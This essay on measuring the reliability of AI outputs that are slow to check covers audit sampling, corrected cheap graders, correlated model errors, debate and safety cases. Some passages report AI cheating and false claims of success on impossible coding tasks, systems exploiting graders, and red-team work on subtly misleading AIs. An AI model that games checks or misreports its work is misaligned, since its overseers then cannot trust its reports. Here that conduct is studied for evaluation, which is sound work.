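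METR published an update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on skills relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

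The difficulty scale is less certain for longer tasks because few people will spend weeks on a task just to time it. METR already relied on expert estimates for some tasks in the older suite. In the running example, if a task that experts estimate at 64 hours takes between 32 and 128, the first curve gives a success rate from 65% to 43%, before accounting for chance.

### Learning from forecasts that resolve sooner

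In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests using forecasts over one to 12 months as a laboratory for forecasts whose outcomes are years away.

For very short forecasts, such as what tomorrow's newspaper will report, AI systems could write the questions, make the predictions and check the answers the next day. This would provide enough data for a forecaster to learn patterns that nobody can put into words. Forecasts over one to 12 months provide less data, but researchers can assign different strategies to different systems, verify that the systems follow them and see which strategies do best. For forecasts beyond a year, Finnveden expects there to be no outcomes to train on, so developers would depend on human feedback. The experiments on one- to 12-month forecasts would show them which kinds of argument and which ways of working with an AI system tend to produce accurate forecasts.

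Finnveden wants these lessons to be interpretable, so that they generalise sensibly to longer forecasts. A useful lesson might be that arguments from analogy tend to work badly. A 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for reasons nobody understands would be much less useful.

A system might do well on questions about the next six months because it has learned to predict that nothing will change. If the chance of change is 2% a month, that prediction is right 89% of the time over six months but only 9% over ten years. People who know the system uses this rule can see that it will fail over longer periods, but if the rule is hidden in an unreadable prompt, they see only the good score.

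An evaluator can also apply the hidden-results test here, by drawing lessons from forecasts over one to three months and checking whether they still hold for forecasts over nine to twelve months. If a lesson fails over that range, the evaluator has little reason to trust it for ten-year forecasts.

Finnveden proposes a second kind of experiment, in which a red team (people who try to make a system fail) makes the AI as subtly misleading as possible. If people who rely on its advice then make terrible medium-range forecasts without noticing, developers should assume a deceptive system could also mislead people about the long term. He also suggests training a capable model without data from the last three years, or even the last 30 or 300. Researchers could then test its long-range forecasts against known outcomes, though the longer periods would require a lot of artificial training data.

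### Differences that no difficulty scale captures

A system may perform well on a hard test and still fail in use because the circumstances differ. Greenblatt considers projects in which thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies work for months and take actions too risky or costly to try even once in a test.

He worries least about duration. If the systems will work for some months after people hand over control, developers can run a test that lasts a fifth as long and then extrapolate by only a factor of five. On the line in the worked example, that would still lower a 75% success rate to about 51%. He worries more about the time experts would need to check the test's output.

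A small trial can also make an AI system look better, relative to people, than it would be on a large project. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison of AI agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though it called this figure very uncertain. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated the largest budget at which each was still better value than people, which ranged from zero to $3,300. In earlier tests, METR had also seen agents do well on small, cheap tasks and fall behind people as budgets grew.

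A mistake too rare to show up in a test can still happen many times when many copies of an AI are running. If 1% of outputs contain a seriously harmful mistake, a test of 50 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none, but a thousand copies producing one output each would make about ten. Copies can also influence each other. Greenblatt worries that groups of AI systems could form echo chambers and stop changing their minds. Testing a single copy would not reveal this.

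Some actions, such as building a more capable AI system or lobbying a government, are too dangerous or expensive to test directly. An evaluator can test the preparation, such as by having experts review the system's plan, but cannot observe the consequences. A test in which the system can correct its mistakes may also overstate its reliability on one-off decisions. Suppose a system makes a serious error on 20% of tasks, and detects and repairs three quarters of those errors when it can. It would succeed on 95% of tasks where repair is possible and 80% where it is not.

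Greenblatt suggests running large trials on work that is useful but not immediately dangerous, then moving gradually towards the actual task. This gives evaluators a chance to notice problems that grow with scale, but it cannot measure the success rate of an action nobody has taken.

### How much ordinary changes matter

Even without such extreme differences, real work is usually longer and messier than a test, but there are reasons to expect this to do little harm to AI performance. Greenblatt argues that AI companies have strong incentives to fix problems that are easy to see, reduce productivity and show up quickly, including problems with long autonomous projects. In early 2026, a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that AI agents had done some very long software tasks better than their measured horizons suggested.

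However, those incentives are weakest for problems that take months to notice, and software is unusually easy to test. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November update also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff found none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's tracker reports that performance falls substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

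In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark tells people almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. A program could score every original task, none involved other autonomous agents, and few required careful use of limited resources or penalized single mistakes. These differences are a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job a system can take over, but a weaker reason not to use the same kind of curve for new tasks that closely resemble the tested ones.

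Recent data from companies also suggest that the changes matter. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research work, in which OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates are far below what a benchmark horizon of a working week would suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI systems can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models tested on Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

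Part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR's human times are for someone new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher who already knows the code may finish the same task much faster. A four-hour task at OpenAI could therefore be much longer on METR's scale. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which makes its trend harder to interpret.

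The success rate depended much more on the type of work than on its length. It fell by 11 percentage points between the two groups of task lengths, but ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. An evaluator who fits one curve to all of this work could predict the average well and still be badly wrong about a particular assignment. Fitting a separate curve to each type of work is safer, even though each curve then rests on fewer results.

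METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at very different levels. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Fast progress on software therefore does not show how reliably a system reviews clinical trials, and an evaluator needs at least a few checked reviews to estimate that.

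## Checking new outputs with samples, cheap graders and AI help

An evaluator has to check some of a system's new outputs to find out how good they are. In the running example, there are 1,000 new outputs and enough expert time for 50 audits, which are full checks that take 40 hours each. A cheap grader, such as an automated test, an AI judge or a one-hour human review, can cover all 1,000 outputs but makes mistakes. The evaluator can use the audits to measure those mistakes and correct for them.

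### Choosing which outputs to audit

The evaluator should wait until the system has finished all its outputs, then draw the 50 at random from the complete list. That way, neither the system nor its developers can know in advance which outputs will get a full check.

Auditing only the outputs that look most doubtful tends to underestimate the system's reliability. Suppose 730 of the 1,000 outputs are right, so the system's reliability is 73%. An AI judge passes 850 outputs, of which 710 are right, and fails 150, of which 20 are right. An evaluator who audits only the failed outputs will find that about 13% are right, and one who audits only the passed outputs will find that about 84% are.

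Auditing doubtful outputs does find more errors, which helps developers who want to fix them. The evaluator can still get an unbiased estimate by sampling at random within each group and weighting the results by the size of the group:

$$R = 0.85\,R_{\text{passed}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{failed}}$$

With 25 audits of passed outputs and 25 of failed ones, the evaluator can expect to find about 26 errors, compared with 13 or 14 in an ordinary random sample. The standard error is 6.4 points, compared with 6.3 for the random sample. With 43 audits of passed outputs and seven of failed ones, the standard error drops to 5.2 points, but the evaluator can expect to find only about 13 errors. Every output needs some chance of selection. If the evaluator never audits outputs that the judge passes with high confidence, the audits provide no evidence about them.

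### Correcting a cheap grader

Evaluators can also draw an ordinary random sample and use it to correct the grader's overall pass rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a success rate, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

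where $f$ is the grader's verdict (1 for pass, 0 for fail), $y$ is the expert's verdict, $N$ is the number of outputs the grader has scored and $n$ is the number of audits. The first term is the grader's pass rate. The second is the amount by which the grader was too generous in the audited sample.

Suppose the 50 audits give these results:

| | Expert finds it right | Expert finds it wrong |
|---|---|---|
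| Grader passes it | 35 | 7 |
| Grader fails it | 1 | 7 |

In the sample of 50 outputs, the grader wrongly passed seven and wrongly failed one, so it overstated the pass rate by six in 50, or 12 percentage points. It passed 85% of all the outputs, so the corrected pass rate is 73%.

The standard error combines the uncertainty in both terms:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.146}{50}+\frac{0.128}{1000}} \approx 5.5 \text{ points}$$

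The audits alone would have given an estimate of 72%, with a standard error of 6.3 points. The evaluator would need about 65 audits to reduce the standard error to 5.5 points without the grader, so the grader saves about 15 audits, or 600 expert hours. Even with the grader, the 95% interval is wide, from about 62% to 84%.

An evaluator who trusted the grader would report a precise but wrong estimate of 85%, with a standard error of about one point. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that treating predicted labels as real observations leads researchers to find effects that do not exist. The same mistake could make one system look better than another only because the grader scores it more leniently.

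The method also assumes that the grader was fixed before the audits. If the evaluator rewrites the AI judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the 50 expert verdicts, it will look more accurate on those outputs than it is on the other 950. The evaluator should tune the judge on older checked outputs instead.

### How good the grader has to be

A cheap grader saves little expert time unless it agrees closely with the slow check. The table shows how the standard error changes with the grader's mistakes when the system's true reliability is about 73%:

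| Mistakes in 50 audits | Standard error | Audits needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wrongly passed, 1 wrongly failed | 3.2 points | About 200 |
| 7 wrongly passed, 1 wrongly failed | 5.5 points | About 65 |
| 12 wrongly passed, 3 wrongly failed | 7.4 points | About 36 |

In the last row, using the grader is worse than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the grader's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.67, which lowers the standard error from 5.5 to 5.2 points. For the poor grader in the last row, the best weight is close to zero, so the result is about the same as from audits alone.

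When outputs far outnumber audits, a well-weighted grader reduces the number of audits needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. The correlation in the running example is about 0.58, so the grader saves about a third of the audits. To save three quarters, it would need a correlation of 0.87.

The evaluator can use this to plan how many audits to run. Reaching a standard error of five points takes about 79 audits without a grader and about 55 with this one. The figure of 55 depends on a guess about how good the grader is, and the first few audits may show that the guess was wrong.

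### Automated tests and maintainers' judgements

Software is useful for measuring how much a fast grader's verdicts differ from a slow one's, because automated tests run in seconds and a project's maintainers can judge whether they would accept the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three public projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI systems had written to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each one.

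The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI-written code were probably a matter of taste or chance. METR therefore divided each AI system's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the automated tests gave scores about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did, compared with 35 points before it. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

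The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. The tests seemed to fail valid changes only rarely. When maintainers looked at a small set of changes that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only one of 27 problems. But OpenAI notes that such tests can be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular change. An evaluator should therefore audit some failed outputs too.

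The AI systems each had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, as a human programmer usually would. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current systems. It may also change over time, because the maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to improve more slowly than the test scores, though this result depended on which models METR included. A correction measured on one system may therefore not apply to its successor.

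In an earlier comparison from METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none that a project could accept without more work. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, for tasks that had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

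Despite these results, the code might have satisfied someone who wanted a first draft. The evaluator has to decide what counts as good enough before the audits begin, because the corrected rate is an estimate of whatever the auditors measure.

### Agreement between models

Many slow-to-check tasks have no automated tests, so evaluators look for other signals that take little compute. One is whether a second model agrees with the answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran the first model's answer through a second model and measured how low a probability the second model assigned to each word. This took very little compute because the second model did not have to generate any text.

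Each signal's score is how often it was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise scored 73% on average, and the first model's uncertainty about its own answer scored 59%. The advantage was greatest when the first model was confidently wrong. For one pair of models of similar size, surprise scored 90% and uncertainty scored 50%.

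The second model did not always help, and on some general-knowledge questions the first model's own uncertainty was the better signal. The experiments also used small models (at most 8 billion parameters) and questions with short answers, so the results may not carry over to long reports. A report on sixty clinical trials contains thousands of words that any competent model would rate as likely, and its main fault may be a trial it leaves out.

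A score of 73% is high enough to help evaluators choose which outputs to audit, but too low to replace audits. Suppose 270 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the suspicion scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. The 200 most suspicious outputs would then include about 107 wrong ones, about twice as many as 200 outputs picked at random. But about 20% of the other 800 would also be wrong.

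### Mistakes that models share

Agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are right about 98% of the time when they agree. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They are then right only 91% of the time when they agree, so the error rate among agreed answers is more than four times as high.

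*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

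Asking more models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because weaker models' answers counted just as much.

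Shared mistakes also distort AI judges' scores. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overestimated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underestimated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. This underestimation matters when an evaluator uses an older model to judge a newer one.

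*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favoured models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the Qwen model 41%. An evaluator who uses such a judge to compare systems should audit a random sample of each system's answers and calculate a separate correction for each system.

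### Consistency and stated confidence

Evaluators can also test whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. If a system gives a 30% chance that a central bank will cut rates by June and a 20% chance that it will do so by December of the same year, evaluators can tell that at least one forecast is wrong without waiting for the outcome. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. For example, they found that GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible.

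For a research question, the evaluator can run the system twice, giving it the trials in a different order the second time, and compare the conclusions. If the two runs contradict each other on 20% of questions, at least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so the error rate averaged over the two runs is at least 10%. The comparison can't set an upper limit on the error rate, because a system that misreads the same faulty trial in the same way every time will be consistent even when its conclusions are wrong.

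Asking a system how confident it is takes even less work. Gorbett and Jana also tried asking a model whether an answer was correct, but this was much less informative than measuring its surprise. Stated confidence may still be useful on some tasks, and an evaluator can test it on the audited outputs. If the system stated 90% confidence in ten of the 50 audited outputs, about nine of those ten should be right. But even a system whose confidence is accurate would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so 50 audits can reveal only large errors in its confidence.

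### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a system can sometimes make a slow check fast by writing its proof in a formal language, such as Lean, so that a small program can check that every step follows from the previous ones. The program rejects a proof with a missing step, however well it reads, which removes the problem of glossed-over steps that the First Proof referees noticed.

People still have to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. A valid proof can be useless if a definition is slightly wrong or an added assumption makes the theorem trivial. The evaluator should have an expert read the statement, the definitions and any assumptions, and should then audit a random sample of the expert's checks.

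Formal proofs can save experts time. Refereeing 350 of the mathematical findings that OpenAI released in October 2026 would take 14,000 expert hours, at 40 hours each. If each finding had a complete formal proof and an expert needed two hours to check its formal statement, the total would be 700 hours.

Few other slow-to-check tasks allow this. A program can rerun the pooled analysis in a report on clinical trials and confirm the arithmetic, but it cannot prove that the trials were well designed or that the search found every relevant trial.

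### Critique, decomposition and debate

When a program cannot check the work, AI systems may help people check it faster. The simplest method is critique, in which one model lists possible faults in another's output and a person decides which are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. The model also invented faults, but people working with it caught about as many real faults as the model did alone and invented fewer.

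A second method, decomposition, divides the work into parts that are easier to check. For the report on sixty clinical trials, a reviewer could check the description of one trial in half an hour. Checking all sixty would take 30 hours of work, but sixty reviewers could finish in an afternoon. However, if each check is right 99% of the time and all sixty have to be right, the check of the whole report is right only about 55% of the time. Reviewers who each see one trial would also not notice if the report had left out a relevant trial.

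In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Each has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge can focus on the few points in dispute. In a 2018 experiment by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, the judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of each image, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

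Later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Judges did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

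Tasks that are slow to check fall in between. The reviewer of a clinical report has access to all sixty trials but no time to read them, so debaters who point to the right page could help a lot. They would help less if the hard part were deciding how much a flawed trial matters.

Bowkis and colleagues object to both debate and decomposition on the grounds that experts may still disagree about a question such as how relevant one experiment is to a conclusion, even after everything else has been broken into smaller parts. They add that most existing methods assume the answers to the parts are easy to recombine, which is false if the parts share a hidden assumption. They still consider decomposition useful as long as people judge each part better than they judge the whole.

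### Testing AI help on cases that experts have settled

An evaluator needs evidence that AI help leads reviewers to the truth and does not just make them more confident. Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Non-experts answer questions with AI help, and evaluators compare their answers with those of experts to see whether the help worked. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

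Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on AI help in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. The result is encouraging, but the assistant was much weaker than current systems and nobody had trained it to mislead.

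In the running example, the 50 audited outputs can serve as the test cases. Reviewers who have not seen the expert verdicts judge each output in two hours with AI help, and a second group does the same without it. This takes 200 hours in total. The evaluator should also record the AI assistant's own verdicts, because reviewers who copy the assistant add nothing.

Suppose the unaided reviewers are right on 35 outputs and the assisted ones on 43, with 11 verdicts changing from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. If the help had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The overall count can also hide a bias toward approval. If the assistant makes reviewers more likely to pass everything, they will do better on correct outputs and worse on incorrect ones, so the evaluator should report results for correct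 and incorrect outputs separately.

If the test goes well, the evaluator can use the two-hour assisted review as a better cheap grader for the other 950 outputs. Reviewing all of them would take 1,900 hours, nearly as long as the 50 audits, so the evaluator may prefer to review a few hundred.

### Errors that survive approval

All these checks become less reliable if developers train the system to pass them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training removes exactly those 74, eight obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain. The same reviewers would now catch about nine of the 26, or 35%. The system makes far fewer errors than before, but an evaluator who still assumes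 that reviewers catch 74% of them will greatly underestimate how many remain.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people do not expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that tests whether a model is deceptive and saves the test as `scheming_test.py`, a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. AI systems also produce work faster than people can read it, which pressures reviewers to hurry.

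Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic reports a 45% rate of attempted cheating by Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI reports a 29% rate of false claims of success by GPT-5.5. These figures show that AI systems can present failed work as finished. They are weaker evidence that reviewers miss this, because anyone who knows a task is impossible can see at once that a claim of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as tasks become harder to verify.

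Evaluators can turn this into a test that takes little effort by giving the system a set of trials with the decisive data missing and seeing whether it reports that no conclusion is possible. It measures honesty about failure on one kind of task, and developers who know about the test can also train the system to pass it.

Evaluators can also train the system only on the cheap grader's verdicts and keep the slow audits for measurement. A growing gap between the verdicts and the audit results suggests that the system is exploiting the grader, as in Greenblatt's test of training methods. But if even a 40-hour review would miss an error, the audit will count the output as correct.

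Bowkis and colleagues also suggest improving the review, for example by training reviewers, having the system point out its most important decisions, or using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the others' answers and then revise their own. They expect these measures to fall short for the hardest tasks. For further research, they propose that one team have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error escape review.

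### Reviewers who trust too much

People can miss errors even when nobody has hidden them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check an AI agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

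The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between the summaries, so the list may not account for the whole difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

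The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could not measure these effects precisely. Still, an evaluator who only asked reviewers whether the tool helped could easily have concluded that it did.

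AI reviewers can also over-trust. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up in company filings. In a set of 40 briefs, 30% contained one wrong figure. Given the correct rate, the reviewer let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of all 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure.

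Whenever the reviewing model missed an error, it had not looked up the relevant line. Warning it to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error. The experiment tested one model, used planted errors and stated the costs of checking in the instructions, so human reviewers may react differently. Withholding a system's track record is an easy precaution with both model and human reviewers.

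The evaluator can measure how much reviewers miss by planting outputs with known errors among the real ones. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their detection rate is 60%, with an interval from 39% to 78%. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the detection rate for natural errors could be lower. The evaluator should also include some outputs known to be good, as METR did with the human-written changes, to see how often reviewers reject sound work.

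After a long run of clean audits, developers may want to stop checking. Lijo gives a rule for deciding when they have enough evidence to do so. Checking every output is worthwhile if the error rate multiplied by the damage from a missed error is greater than the effort of a check. If a missed error takes 1,000 hours to repair and a check takes 40, the break-even error rate is 4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4%, the evaluator needs 74 audits in a row without an error. These would take 2,960 hours, nearly one and a half times the evaluator's budget.

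## Combining the evidence and deciding how far to rely on the system

An evaluator who lacks the resources for 74 clean audits in a row has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. These may include a score on reference questions, a measurement of easy-to-hard generalisation, a success curve and a corrected estimate from 50 audits. Even if all of them look good, they may all be wrong for the same reason, so they may not be separate reasons for confidence.

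### Ten good results that count for less than two

Suppose ten studies test whether a system is reliable enough for some use. Each study comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the system is reliable enough and 0.3 if it is not. All ten come out favourable. If the studies are independent, the evaluator can multiply their ratios, and together they favour reliability by

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 59{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

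Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes each one favourable at the 0.9 rate even if the system is unreliable. Perhaps all ten used the same AI judge, which never notices when a report leaves out a trial. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.2\times 0.9^{10}+0.8\times 0.3^{10}} \approx 5 \text{ to } 1$$

An evaluator who started out thinking that both answers were equally likely should now be about 83% confident in the system, not 99.998%. Two independent studies would have justified 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1.

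More studies of the same kind hardly help. Three studies give 4.4 to 1, and ten or even a thousand give 5 to 1. The ratio can never exceed one divided by the chance of the flaw, so a 5% chance limits it to 20 to 1 and a 1% chance to 100 to 1. The strength of the combined evidence therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of the flaw, which the evaluator has to guess.

### Where shared errors come from

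Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem in assessments of whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. In their example, an AI system has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. All ten may assume the same theory of what drives a language model's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, the risk is much higher than it appears when the papers are treated as independent evidence, even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

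They name three sources of shared error. AI systems that do the research may share weights and training data, and those trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases. The research may rely on the same assumptions and methods throughout. In the running example, the experts who wrote the reference answers may also have done the audits, and the AI judge may come from the same company as the system.

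Some of these connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique, but it is harder to notice when a group of papers depend on each other even though no two of them are correlated. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at the same time.

Relying on a few key papers would make the connections simpler, but if an AI system picks the papers, the evaluator has to trust that it chose the ones that matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A second system would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the better its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. They also suggest testing whether AI systems can forecast sets of correlated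 events, which requires combining evidence correctly. Both are ideas for future research.

### Choosing the next test

After ten favourable results, nearly all the remaining doubt concerns the shared flaw. An eleventh study with the same AI judge would leave the evaluator's confidence at about 83% (odds of 5 to 1), whether the result was favourable or not. A study without the flaw would be much more informative. A favourable result would raise confidence to about 94% (15 to 1), and an unfavourable one would lower it to 42%.

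Testing for the flaw directly can be better still. The evaluator could delete one important trial from each of 20 sound reports and see whether the judge detects the omission. Suppose this check reveals the flaw 80% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the odds rise to 21 to 1. If it finds the flaw, they fall back to even, because the ten studies no longer count as evidence.

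The evaluator should choose new tests that could not fail in the same way as the earlier ones, such as tests with a different judge, other experts or questions from another source. A small audit by people who had no part in the earlier work can be more useful than another large benchmark.

### Belief networks and safety cases

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each fact. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to use such networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. The ten-study example is a small network in which the system's reliability and the shared flaw both have arrows to every result. The table for each result gives the chance that it is favourable:

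| | No shared flaw | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable system | 90% | 90% |
| Unreliable system | 30% | 90% |

A program can then calculate the odds for any combination of results. The evaluator has to write down the 20% chance of a shared flaw, so colleagues can challenge it. But the network includes only the flaws that somebody thought of. The evaluator can add an entry for an unknown flaw, though its probability is a guess and limits the total in the same way. Large networks also need many more guesses, since a result with ten possible yes-or-no causes has a table with 1,024 rows.

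A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The same structure works for reliability, where the main claim might be that at least 80% of the system's reports on clinical trials are correct. That claim would depend on smaller ones: that the evaluator chose the audited reports at random, that the auditors can recognise a correct report, that new reports will resemble the audited ones, and that the developers have not changed the system since the audit. Setting out the claims this way makes it easy to see that a perfect audit score cannot make up for auditors who don't notice when a report leaves out a trial.

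A safety case still requires judgement. Carlsmith notes that making one is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues consider this step one of the hardest to supervise.

### What an undetected error costs

Odds of 5 to 1 may be enough for one use and far too low for another. Let $G$ be the gain from using a correct output, $L$ the loss from using a wrong one that nobody catches, and $R$ the system's reliability. Using the outputs without a full check pays off on average when $RG > (1-R)L$, or

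$$R > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose a correct report on clinical trials saves 60 expert hours:

| Use of the report | Loss from an undetected error | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notes for an expert who will redo the analysis | 20 hours | 25% |
| Briefing that colleagues can correct later | 200 hours | 77% |
| Basis for a treatment guideline | 5,000 hours | 98.8% |

The corrected estimate in the previous section was 73%, with an interval from 62% to 84%. That is good enough for the notes, inconclusive for the briefing and much too low for the guideline. Even 50 correct answers out of 50 would not be enough for the guideline, because a system with a failure rate near 6% could still get that score. Hours are a poor measure of harm to patients, so a hospital might reasonably set a higher threshold than the formula gives.

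The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether people can undo it. Bowkis and colleagues note that science has often recovered from bad judgement because researchers kept testing and revising their ideas. This works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. It could fail completely if an overoptimistic safety assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous system before anybody finds the error. Carlsmith similarly argues that bad research on making AI systems more capable may ruin a training run, after which the developers try again, but a flawed safety case may not leave them a second chance.

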